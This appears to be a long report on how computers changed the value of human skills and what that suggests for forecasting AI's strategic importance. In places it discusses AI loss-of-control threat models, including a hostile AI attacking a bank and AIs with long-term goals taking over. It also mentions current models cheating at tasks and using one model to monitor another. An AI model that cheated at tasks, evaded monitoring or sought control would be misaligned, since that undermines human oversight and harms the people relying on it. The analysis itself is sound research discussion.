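# Human Skills That Computers Took Over, and What They Suggest for Forecasting Which AI Capabilities Will Matter

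## What can happen to a skill when a machine does the work

Computing machines have taken over several skills that once set experts apart, including calculating by hand or in the head, estimating with a slide rule, drafting maps and choosing chess moves. Some experts lost their living, others became more productive and better paid, and in some trades the gains went to newcomers who had never learned the old skill. People who try to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) use these cases as precedents for judging which AI abilities will change who holds wealth and power and which will simply become cheap.

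A ten-dollar calculator outdoes every human computer (a person who did calculations for a living), yet nobody thinks calculators have power or give it to their owners. The question behind many of these forecasts is whether an AI system that outdid every military strategist or every scientist by a similar margin would matter as little.

What the calculator suggests about AI depends on why it matters so little. The reason may be that anyone can buy one, in which case an AI strategist that only one government had would be very different. Or perhaps arithmetic was only part of the work, and somebody still had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. In that case, it hardly matters how many people own the machine, and a forecaster should ask how much of the work it leaves for people. Or perhaps skill at arithmetic never brought much power, since human computers were highly skilled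 but took instructions from others. The calculator example fits all three explanations equally well, so we can't use it to choose between them.

### Five measures of a skill's value

The "value" of a skill can mean several things, which people tend to confuse. It can mean the price a buyer pays for the output, such as a completed sum or a finished map. It can mean the expert's wage, the number of people employed, or the respect that others give to someone who has the skill. It can also mean how much better a person, firm or state with the skill does than competitors who lack it.

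These measures can move in opposite directions, as price and employment did in American cotton textiles. Output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century and cloth became far cheaper, but people bought a hundred times as much of it, so the mills took on more workers. The economist James Bessen describes this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). He found that textiles, steel and car-making all went through decades in which productivity and employment rose together before employment fell.

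Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two American occupations that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. Autor and Thompson argue that computers took over the accounting clerks' routine entries and left them the harder problems, but took over the more expert part of the inventory clerks' work and left them counting and stocking. Looking only at wages would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from looking only at employment about which group computers had helped.

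A skill's prestige is harder to measure, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a comparison in which a clerk added a column of figures in a minute and a half with its machine and in nine minutes by hand. The company quoted a former president of Harvard as saying that nobody should be given work a machine can do. A manufacturer's sales literature is a poor guide to public opinion, but the remark suggests how quickly a respectable skill can come to look like drudgery. Demand for calculation was growing rapidly at the time. Nordhaus (2007), who recounts the anecdote in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that manufacturers built about 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. He also found that the price of a given amount of calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between the manual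 methods of 1850 and the computers of 2006.

A skill can stop giving people an advantage over rivals even as its output becomes more useful. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, and nobody else could match them. Neil Thompson, in an article from MIT Sloan, called this knowledge "a real differentiator" for the drivers who once relied on it. Now that a phone gives any driver a good route for free, more people find their way efficiently, and that ability no longer gives any driver an advantage.

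A skill can also stay valuable after machines become better at it if the rules keep machines out of the competition, as they do in chess but not in wars or markets. The best chess players can't beat a program on an ordinary laptop, but they still win titles and fees because they play against other people.

### Substitutes, complements and rivals

A *substitute* for a skill is something that does the same work and so lowers what the skill earns. A *complement* makes the skill more valuable when the two are used together. One machine is often both at once, for different people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, use the taxi trade to make this point. Digital maps were a substitute for the London driver's memory, and taxi drivers' wages fell. For people who could drive but did not know the streets, the same maps were a complement, since they could now carry passengers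 for money. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018; by 2023, according to Agrawal and colleagues, more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. (That is a count of heads and not of hours, and many of them drive part-time.)

*Scarcity value* is the part of a skill's worth that exists because few people or machines can supply it. Drinking water is useful but cheap where it is plentiful, and the same is now largely true of arithmetic. New kinds of work can also create scarcity value. People who do them earn a premium because their expertise is still rare, according to *What makes new work different from more work?*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of research by Autor and three co-authors.

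*Positional value* is worth that depends on being better than rivals, not on the amount produced. A lawyer who is twice as good as she was last year has gained nothing in court if the opposing lawyer has improved as much. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) traces the idea's complicated history. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976 for things whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as Old Masters and leadership jobs. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later applied it to goods, such as education, whose worth to the holder depends on the holder's rank. This report's usage is closer to theirs, but Hirsch's sense explains why rank matters. If the number of top jobs cannot grow, they go to whoever ranks highest, and a tool that improves every candidate equally does not change who gets them.

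A *strategic capability* lets its holder gain lasting economic, military or political advantage over others. Usefulness alone is not enough. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a rough formula for deciding which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of a state. It multiplies three factors:

- importance, meaning economic or military usefulness;
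- externality, meaning costs or benefits that firms and individual military organisations will not take into account if left to themselves;
- nationalization, meaning the degree to which those effects favour one nation over its rivals.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors, so a good that scores near zero on any of them scores near zero overall. Machine guns matter in war, but modern armies can readily buy or make them, so Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic. The pocket calculator seems not to qualify for much the same reason. However, their formula does not quite match the definition given above. They note that even nuclear weapons might score low if governments already take full account of their effects, and it would be odd to infer that nuclear weapons give their holders no advantage. It is still useful to ask who else can get an impressive ability.

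A skill is *erased* when its output becomes cheap, the wages, jobs and edge of the people who had it shrink, and no other group gains a comparable advantage, though the skill's prestige may last a while longer. It is *amplified* when its output becomes cheap but the same experts earn more, or find more work, and pull further ahead of people without their training. Its value has *moved to other people* when the old experts lose wages, jobs or edge and somebody else gains them, as the drivers with phones did. The Scientific American opinion piece *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future* gives a similar example: NASA now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it did human computers in the 1960s.

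Some cases fit more than one label, depending on the measure used. Judged by wages, the skill of the accounting clerks who kept their jobs was amplified, but the occupation shrank by almost a third. The measure therefore has to be stated with any classification. Wages and employment are the natural measures for questions about livelihoods, and advantage over rivals is the natural measure for questions about power.

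### A worked example

Cheaper output can create jobs in one trade and destroy them in another. A hypothetical firm of 100 people who calculate the loads on bridges helps show why. Each commission takes one person 40 hours, or a week's work. Arithmetic takes 30 of those hours, and the other 10 go to setting up the problem, which means deciding which forces matter and which equations connect them. Then a machine does the arithmetic at no cost, and a commission needs only 10 hours of a person's time.

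Suppose each commission takes a quarter of the labour it used to, hourly wages stay the same, and the price is proportional to the cost of labour. The price then also falls to a quarter. How many more commissions customers order depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If this elasticity, e, is the same at every price, the number of orders is multiplied by 4^e. Since each order takes a quarter of the labour, employment changes by a factor of 4^e ÷ 4, or 4^(e−1).

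| Elasticity (e) | Commissions a week | Hours of human work | People needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 2,000 | 50 | half |
| 1 | 400 | 4,000 | 100 | unchanged |
| 2 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 400 | four times |

This reasoning simplifies Bessen's model, in which employment also grows with productivity if the elasticity of demand is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

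In all three rows, people do no arithmetic, so skill at arithmetic has lost its scarcity value at the firm whether it halves or quadruples its staff. Whether the original employees benefit from a boom depends on whether people who were good at arithmetic are also good at setting up problems, which the table does not show. If so, the machine has amplified their expertise; otherwise, the new jobs go to others.

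The example also leaves out, among other things, that elasticity changes. When a product is expensive, many people want more of it than they can afford, so a price cut increases orders a lot. Once most needs are met, a further cut adds few orders. Bessen roughly estimates that elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, and from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel. The bridge firm would grow to nearly five times its current size with the 1810 cotton figure, but shrink to about a quarter of its current size with the 1995 one.

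Wages also change. If few people can set up problems, a firm that wants 400 of them will have to pay more, and the price will then fall by less than three-quarters. Some early evidence suggests that AI can raise wages where it takes over the easier work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. The study found that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT launched, wages rose slightly for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI.

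The price also doesn't have to follow the cost of labour. The machine's owner may charge for its use, or the firm may face little competition and keep the savings. Most models of this kind assume that people who lose their jobs, like the 50 in the first row, move smoothly into other work, perhaps at lower pay. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) counts this assumption among the limits of the approach. The example also treats the 10 hours as independent of the other 30, though people may learn to set up the problem by doing the sums.

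The formula counts commissions but leaves out two things that bear directly on strategy. The first is rivalry. If two contractors are bidding for the same bridge and both can suddenly afford four times as many calculations, both may design better bridges without either gaining on the other.

The second concerns what happens as the machine takes over the remaining 10 hours. With an elasticity of 2, cutting human work to a single hour per commission would multiply employment by 40. Cutting it to nothing would reduce employment to zero, whatever the elasticity, because, as Bessen points out, demand for the product would no longer create demand for workers. Employment would probably stop growing well before the last hour, since customers would eventually have enough bridges. But the drop from 40 times to zero shows how misleading a trend drawn from partial automation could be about complete automation.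 Nearly all the historical evidence comes from partial automation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

### Three views

There are three main views of what this history implies for AI. The first is that a skill machines have mastered becomes cheap and adds little to anyone's strategic position. Barak and Edelman defend a version of this view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. The second is that value moves to the work machines leave to people, so forecasters should look for the next scarce skill and who holds it. The third is that the precedents are a poor guide, because calculators and chess programs each did one kind of work, whereas *general AI*, meaning AI that can learn most kinds of cognitive work, would take over the remaining work too.

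## The view that mastered skills become cheap and add little to strategy

Barak and Edelman open their essay with human computers and the ten-dollar calculator, then turn to chess. The essay appeared on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had in mind the text generator GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E, and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Their remarks about what AI can do are therefore out of date. Their main argument, about how much anyone gains from being clever at long-range planning, depends much less on the AI of 2022.

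They expected AI to surpass people within a few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of scientific discovery. But they doubted that AI systems would end up in charge as a result. They call that outcome "loss of control", in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity.

They also grant that chess is a more worrying precedent than arithmetic. A chess program needs no human help, and nobody fully understands how a program like AlphaZero picks its moves. AlphaZero also learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets a reward when it succeeds. It will sacrifice its queen to win the game much later, and a system that made similar sacrifices outside a game could be dangerous.

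### Short-term work and long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman call work short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper. They call leading a company or country long-term work, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

The labels are a little misleading. Designing a bridge counts as short-term work, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design's stability before anyone builds it. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return is also short-term, while devising a strategy to maximise a company's market value over ten years is long-term. They also consider a task's complexity and the number of people or other agents whose behaviour the planner has to anticipate. They class an AI system that drives a car or trades shares as short-term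 AI, even though it acts in the world.

The two are not always easy to tell apart. One reader of the essay pointed out that Richard Hamilton had a plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone could tell whether it would work.

### Two hypotheses about loss of control

According to Barak and Edelman, loss of control requires two things to be true:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals. By "powerful" they mean far better than all of today's humans across many fields.
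2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. A country or company that used only short-term AI would then be at a severe disadvantage.

Barak and Edelman accept the first claim for the sake of argument and dispute the second. The second matters because an AI system that tried to take over would face people who had AI programmers, AI security analysts and AI scientists working for them. Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

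Suppose a hostile AI system tries to break into a bank. If the bank has an equally good system for finding and closing holes in its software, the attacker's hacking skill may gain it very little. To win, it would need some other advantage, such as better planning. The calculator comparison is supposed to show that, for AI too, a skill both sides can buy does not decide the contest, however far it exceeds what people can do alone.

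They argue against the second hypothesis partly on the grounds that people could take useful components out of a long-term AI and leave its goals behind. Researchers were already finding usable parts inside neural networks, and the chess program Stockfish had borrowed ideas from AlphaZero without adopting its training method. People can also often check an answer they could not have found, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover.

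They also doubted that developers could easily train an AI to pursue distant goals. If a system gets its reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of reaching a dead end, its chance of getting any reward is (1 − p)^H. With a 1% risk at each step, that chance is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. So they expected developers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks, such as predicting the next word. They argued that a long-term goal would reliably emerge from such training only if it was linked to success at the short task.

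They give the example of a text generator that repeats the word "blah". After ten repetitions the next "blah" is easy to predict, so a system that maximised its total score might make a few bad predictions at the start to get an endless run of good ones. GPT-3 did not do this, because its developers trained it to predict each word of human-written text, not to maximise a total over its own output. This part of the argument is much weaker now, since developers use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks.

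### Why extra intelligence might stop helping

The main objection to the second hypothesis is the essay's Claim 1, that better information processing helps less the further ahead one has to look. Barak and Edelman compare planning to forecasting the weather. Large computer simulations of the atmosphere beat simple methods by a wide margin when forecasting days to weeks ahead. Further out, their forecasts drift towards the seasonal average, which anyone can look up.

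Small errors in a forecast grow over time. Suppose a weather forecaster's error doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately then extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends it by only about 20. If long-range strategy is like this, even an enormous advantage in intelligence would let a planner see only modestly further ahead. Beyond that point, the planner would do no better than someone using a sensible rule of thumb.

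Proponents of this view find support in the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Tetlock advises forecasters to focus on questions of intermediate difficulty, where effort improves their predictions, and to skip those that simple rules can answer or on which even elaborate statistics do no better than chance.

They argue that the same holds for people's jobs, using scores that Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The scores cover only men. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around the average.

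| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

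If the scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large firm did better than about 80% of the men tested, and the average doctor better than about 88%. Yet the heads of large firms earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

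The figures only weakly support the claim. Doctors and economists also score far less than three standard deviations above the mean, yet the essay expects cognitive skill to matter most in jobs like these. The same test would therefore suggest that information processing is not the key to medicine. Company heads' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85. Ability may help people run larger organisations, though the pattern could also reflect who gets the chance to run one. And differences among Swedish men may be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

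Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer chief executives than they now hire. They find this implausible, given how much companies already pay their chief executives.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman conclude from Claim 1 that an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive. A manager can test the engineer's design, and the engineer's work falls within the range where better information processing helps.

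They imagine two ways for a company to use AI in its strategy. The first, which they think could well be useful, is an AI adviser that might suggest, for example, selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The adviser can explain the suggestion in terms of market share, which people understand, and human managers can decide whether to follow it and then see whether market share rises. The second is an AI chief executive, which would add something only if it followed strategies that nobody could break down in this way. The board would have to trust the system until the end, because there would be no measurable progress along the way and no short explanation of why the plan was good, much as the only full justification for a queen sacrifice in chess may be an immense tree of moves and replies.

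They doubt that a sensible board would do so, or that such strategies work well in a world much less predictable than chess. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman "gut feeling" for business, but saw no sign of one in 2022. A board might come to trust such a system because of its record, as boards often trust people. But a record takes years to build, and a good one may be due to luck.

They then apply this reasoning to six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might develop, listed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

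| Superpower | The advantage that Barak and Edelman expect AI to have |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Large: AI may assist or replace specialists |
| Technology research | Large, for the same reason |
| Economic productivity | Large, for the same reason |
| Intelligence amplification (improving AI systems) | Real, but hardware may limit it |
| Social manipulation | Doubtful |
| Strategizing | Small, because of Claim 1 |

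On intelligence amplification, they point to "scaling laws", which relate an AI system's performance to the data and computation that go into it. If most progress comes from adding computation, an AI can't improve itself without limit by rewriting its own code and has to get more hardware. On social manipulation, they offer little more than a joke that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows the limits of greater intelligence.

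The first three rows of the table are a reason not to take the essay as proof that AI skills will not matter strategically. Hacking and technology research are short-term work by the essay's definition, but a state far ahead of its rivals in both could do them a lot of harm. Barak and Edelman would not deny this. They deliberately set aside the dangers of people using AI against other people and ask only whether AI would beat people who have AI. Concluding that a mastered skill adds little to anyone's strategic position also requires assuming that rivals can get comparable systems at about the same time.

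### What would prove the view wrong

On this view, AI's lead over people will be widest in work that can be checked soon after it is done, and will shrink as results take longer to judge. The view also implies that organisations led by people will remain competitive with those led by AI, provided that both can use AI specialists.

A fairly direct test could disprove the second part. It would use 100 pairs of similar firms with the same capital and the same AI engineers. An AI system would set strategy in one firm of each pair, and human leaders would set it in the other. If the AI-led firms were well ahead in most pairs after ten years, the view would be wrong. The human leaders could use AI advice that they were able to evaluate, but they would have to make the strategic decisions themselves. If they simply did whatever an AI strategist told them, both firms would in effect be AI-led.

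Forecasting offers a quicker test of Claim 1. Researchers could compare an AI system with AI-assisted people and with a simple rule, on questions that resolve in a month, a year and five years. According to Claim 1, the AI's margin over both should shrink towards zero as the time to resolution grows. If the margin were as large at five years as at one month, Claim 1 would be false for questions of that kind.

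An AI that outdid every programmer or mathematician would not be evidence against the view, which predicts such an AI. The mere existence of an AI that makes long-term plans would not be evidence against it either, since the essay allows for one. This makes the view awkward to rely on, because if it is wrong, the evidence would appear late.

The prediction that mastered skills become cheap is easier to check, and the evidence so far supports it. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Barak, 2025) notes that the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 when an AI first manages it costs $1 three years later. A country or firm held back only by price could therefore afford the capability within a few years. But three years can be a long time in a war, and a lower price does not help a rival if the owner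 refuses to supply it.

### How Barak's view has changed

Barak now works at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and is still a professor at Harvard. He remains optimistic that people can keep control of AI, but his reasons have changed.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) predicts that AI will reach "AGI level" in its technical capabilities within two to four years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what the first section called general AI.) The essay argues that the damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today the country is poor and isolated. Similarly, the essay argues, people could survive a hostile superintelligence if the AI systems on their side had more computing power.

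This keeps the 2022 idea that both sides will have AI, but it no longer depends on Claim 1, so it would hold even if AI were much better than people at strategy. However, it requires people to be able to trust very capable AI systems of their own, whereas in the 2022 essay they relied on systems with only short-term goals.

By November 2025 he was also less sure that long projects were a separate kind of work. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* assumes for simplicity that the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months. People break long projects into pieces that take a day, a week or a quarter. He believes even Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem, worked through many intermediate results. An AI that could handle pieces of a certain length might therefore be able to do the work of any group of people over any period. That seems right for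 projects whose intermediate results somebody can check, but it is less clear for a national strategy, where a step that looks like progress may turn out to be a mistake years later.

Barak went further in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). An OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. He wrote that this was "clearly a model that can conceive and execute long-term plans!" By the earlier essay's definition, even a long proof is short-term work because mathematicians can check it on its merits, so the remark is not a reversal. The result does more to weaken that essay's doubts about whether AI could learn to carry out long sequences of steps.

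Another passage in the same post is harder to reconcile with the essay. Barak writes that in a contest where one side is much more intelligent, that side could predict its opponent's strategy and use strategies the opponent does not know about. In 2022 he and Edelman had doubted that strategies beyond human comprehension would be of much use. The two views could be compatible if the advantage exists only in short contests, but he does not make that distinction. He also worries that a few people with sole access to the best models could gain strong advantages over everyone else. In one of his scenarios, a country strikes first because AI and robotics have given it a temporary lead.

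On loss of control, he now says he can't fully rule out that each generation of AI will help build a less trustworthy successor. He thinks this is unlikely, mainly because current models fail in limited ways. They misunderstand a task or cheat at it, but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. People can therefore use one model to monitor another. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far.

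In online comments, Barak compared this to asking a student to supervise a twin brother's exam. He argues that it would be foolish with people but works with current models, because each copy does the task in its own instructions. He said he would think differently if models began to show the same persistent long-term goals whatever job they were given. In 2022 he assumed for the sake of argument that an AI with such goals would exist, and his case relied on it having no great advantage. His case now relies much more on such an AI not existing yet, and on people noticing if one appears.

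In his 2026 comments, Barak also gives a different reason for expecting people to stay in charge. The essay held that AI would have little to offer as a leader, whereas he says in the comments that people can choose how much independence to give it. He concedes that handing control to AI might make sense if the aim were to produce as much energy as possible. People's choice to keep control is a less secure safeguard than AI's inability to lead would be, since rivals may choose differently.

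Part of the original argument still holds. In *Math after AI* (2026), Barak cites the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Number theory later became a basis of modern cryptography, and satellite navigation came to rely on relativity. Because basic research can take so long to prove useful, he argues, nobody could quickly verify that AI researchers working without people were doing equally valuable work. He also expects that people will sometimes accept a proof without following every step, as they already accept a computer's answer when it multiplies two large numbers.

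His advice to students leans towards the view that value moves to other work. In *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* (2026), he told Harvard's graduating class that AI can empower people who have initiative, creativity and vision but lack experience or capital. He expects small teams of young people to achieve what used to take companies with hundreds or thousands of employees.

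## The view that value moves to the work left to people

Barak's advice to students assumes that AI will open up work to people without much experience. In *Expertise*, the most developed version of the second view, Autor and Thompson argue that a machine can either open up work to such people or close it off to them, depending on which tasks it takes over.

Autor and Thompson's lecture slides compare two American jobs that both involve preventing collisions. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller $137,380. Both jobs are useful, but only the controller's skill has much scarcity value, because almost any adult could learn to guard a crossing and few can direct aircraft.

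### A ladder of expertise and a bundle of tasks

One of Autor and Thompson's two main assumptions is that a worker can do every task at or below their own level of expertise, and none above it. For example, an accountant who can trace a fraud can also record a payment, but someone who can only record payments can't trace a fraud.

The other is that an occupation's tasks come as a bundle, and each worker has to do all the tasks in it that machines don't. For example, filing travel expenses takes no special skill, but most professionals file their own because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. In earlier economic models of automation, employers could give each task separately to whoever did it most cheaply. Here they can't, so the hardest task left in the bundle determines who can hold the job.

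Suppose workers' skill levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anybody can do a task at level 0. An accounts job consists of opening the post (level 0), recording payments (20) and tracing errors (70). A stockroom job consists of shelving goods (0) and calculating their prices (20). Then a machine takes over the tasks at level 20.

| | Accounts job | Stockroom job |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest task before | Tracing errors (70) | Calculating prices (20) |
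| Share of workers who qualify before | 30% | 80% |
| Hardest task after | Tracing errors (70) | Shelving goods (0) |
| Share of workers who qualify after | 30% | 100% |

In the stockroom, people below level 20 can now apply, and pay falls to that of any job open to everyone. In the accounts office, clerks no longer spend part of the day recording payments, so each handles more accounts. Autor and Thompson assume that customers buy much more when the work gets cheaper, which makes an hour of a clerk's time worth more, and pay rises because nobody new can do the job.

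Autor and Thompson also say that automating the easy tasks shrinks the pool of qualified workers. Their assumptions don't strictly imply this, because tracing errors is as hard as it was before, so the same 30% qualify. In the formal model, employment in such a job stays constant and falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. The pool would shrink if the job gained harder tasks, or if employers had previously let some clerks do only the easy work, but the bundling assumption rules out the second case.

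In the model, as the machine climbs from level 20 towards level 70, it makes the accounts clerks more productive and their pay keeps rising. When the machine reaches 70, their pay drops at once to that of the stockroom workers. Real changes would be less abrupt, but rising pay for a skill is still not good evidence that the skill is safe from machines.

Autor and Thompson study wages, but similar reasoning may apply to rivalry between states. If AI took over the routine parts of military planning and left the hardest judgements to people, countries with excellent strategists would gain the most. If it took over the hardest judgements and left the routine staff work to people, countries without such strategists could catch up, provided they could get the AI.

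### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

The accounting clerks and inventory clerks from the first section looked similar in 1980. Both did a lot of routine paperwork, and the inventory clerks earned slightly more. Computers then took over the easier part of the accounting clerks' work and the harder part of the inventory clerks' work.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks (millions) | 1.62 | 1.11 | −31% |
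| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks (millions) | 0.538 | 1.48 | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Both pairs of changes are in the directions the model predicts. They also differ sharply from those in other occupations, where employment grew by about 49% over the period and pay by about 20%.

However, the accounting clerks did not gain as a group. Their combined hourly pay (the number of clerks multiplied by pay per hour) fell about 5%, from about $21.2 million in 1980 to $20.2 million in 2018. The same figure for the inventory clerks rose from $7.7 million to $18.4 million. The value of accounting expertise rose per person, but employers spent slightly less on it in total, assuming that hours per clerk stayed the same.

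A clerk who stayed in accounting did not necessarily get a 39% raise either. If the less expert clerks left, average pay would have risen even if nobody's own pay had changed. Across all occupations, Autor and Thompson find signs that both the mix of workers and the pay of similar workers changed, but their data are too imprecise to separate the two effects.

Proofreaders resemble the accounting clerks. By 2018 there were 60% fewer of them than in 1980, but their pay was 44% higher. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes a talk in which Autor explained, "Proofreading used to mean spell-checking. Now it's about helping people write."

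Taxi drivers resemble the inventory clerks. Stanford HAI says their employment grew 249% between 2000 and 2020, but the chart in the lecture slides measures that growth from 1980 to 2018. Employment was already 40% above its 1980 level in 2000, so it grew about 150% from 2000 to 2018. Taxi drivers' hourly pay still rose a little after 2000 on this measure, but more slowly than other people's.

### Measuring expertise from the words in job descriptions

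To test the model on more than a few occupations, Autor and Thompson had to rank thousands of tasks by difficulty without relying on their own opinions. They based the ranking on how rare the words in each task's official description were.

The idea is that experts develop special words for things they discuss often and other people discuss rarely. Two economists at a conference will say "elasticity" straight away, but if they meet on a plane, they will use plainer words until they discover they share a profession.

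A word therefore counts as expert if it is rare and appears in only a few subjects. "Elasticity" meets both conditions. "Pernicious" is also rare, but writers on law, literature and medicine all use it, so it is a weak clue to the subject. The word frequencies come from a guide based on about 60,000 samples of text from school and college reading. On its scale, a word that scores ten points lower is ten times rarer. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson reverse the scale so that rarer words score higher, then average the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation.

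The scores are mostly sensible but sometimes odd. With the average occupation set at zero, a housekeeper's task of making beds scores −10.9. An air traffic controller's task of monitoring aircraft on the ground scores 4.2, but a musician's task of singing "a cappella or with musical accompaniment" scores 11.3. Some simple words, such as "mop", are rare in books, so Autor and Thompson correct for them with a list of 3,000 words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds. Some skilled work, such as a physicist's task of devising procedures for the physical testing of materials, scores too low because its description uses only common words.

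The method works worst for managers. The official descriptions of their duties include phrases as vague as "prepare plans", and managerial occupations with higher scores pay slightly less. Barak and Edelman's main claims concern leadership and long-range planning, and this measure is not much use for assessing the expertise those require.

Autor and Thompson then looked for tasks that had disappeared by comparing the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* from 1977 with its O\*NET database from 2018. Because the two often describe the same task in different words, they used a language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They decided how close a match had to be after checking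 600 proposed matches by hand.

File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computer systems. This is arguably the same task with newer equipment, in which case the method exaggerates how much the job changed.

### Results for 303 occupations

Occupations with higher expertise scores pay more. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 16% higher pay in 1980 and 31% higher pay in 2018. Among occupations whose workers had similar education, the differences were about 14% in 1980 and 17% in 2018.

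The more important results concern changes within occupations between 1980 and 2018. Each row of this table gives the effect of one kind of change, holding the other constant.

| Change in the occupation per decade | Predicted change in pay | Predicted change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

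An occupation that simply gains tasks tends to grow and to pay better, as if customers wanted more of its work. When its remaining tasks require more expertise, pay rises but employment falls, as if fewer people could do the job. This difference is the best evidence that the difficulty of the lost tasks matters as well as their number. Pay changes in much the same way whether expertise shifts because tasks disappear or because new ones arrive. The evidence on employment comes mostly from tasks that disappeared.

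The effects are statistically clear, but the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2% of the variation in employment growth. The model may predict the average across many occupations well, but its forecast for a single occupation could easily be wrong.

These correlations also don't establish causation, since employers might add harder tasks to an occupation after its pay has risen for other reasons. Autor and Thompson therefore used the fact that computers mostly replaced routine tasks. About 66% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17% of the new ones. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Expertise would have risen by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and fallen by about two for payroll clerks,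 who earned slightly more in 1980.

This prediction, based only on the content of jobs in 1977, did fairly well for pay. Each standard deviation of predicted gain went with about 5% higher pay. The estimated effect on employment was close to zero. It became large and negative, as the model predicts, only when Autor and Thompson left out telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. Automation and foreign trade had eliminated most of these workers' jobs.

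In the model, every occupation keeps some easy work that machines can't do. These four cases come close to being counterexamples, so they are especially relevant to a forecaster worried about AI taking over entire occupations. There is still some reason to leave them out of an average, since unusual cases can distort it.

### Objections to the model

Autor and Thompson assume that demand elasticity is above one for every occupation, though Bessen's figures for cotton and steel suggest that it often falls well below one as a market matures. A company has only one set of books to keep, however cheap bookkeeping becomes. Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that saturated demand could also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell.

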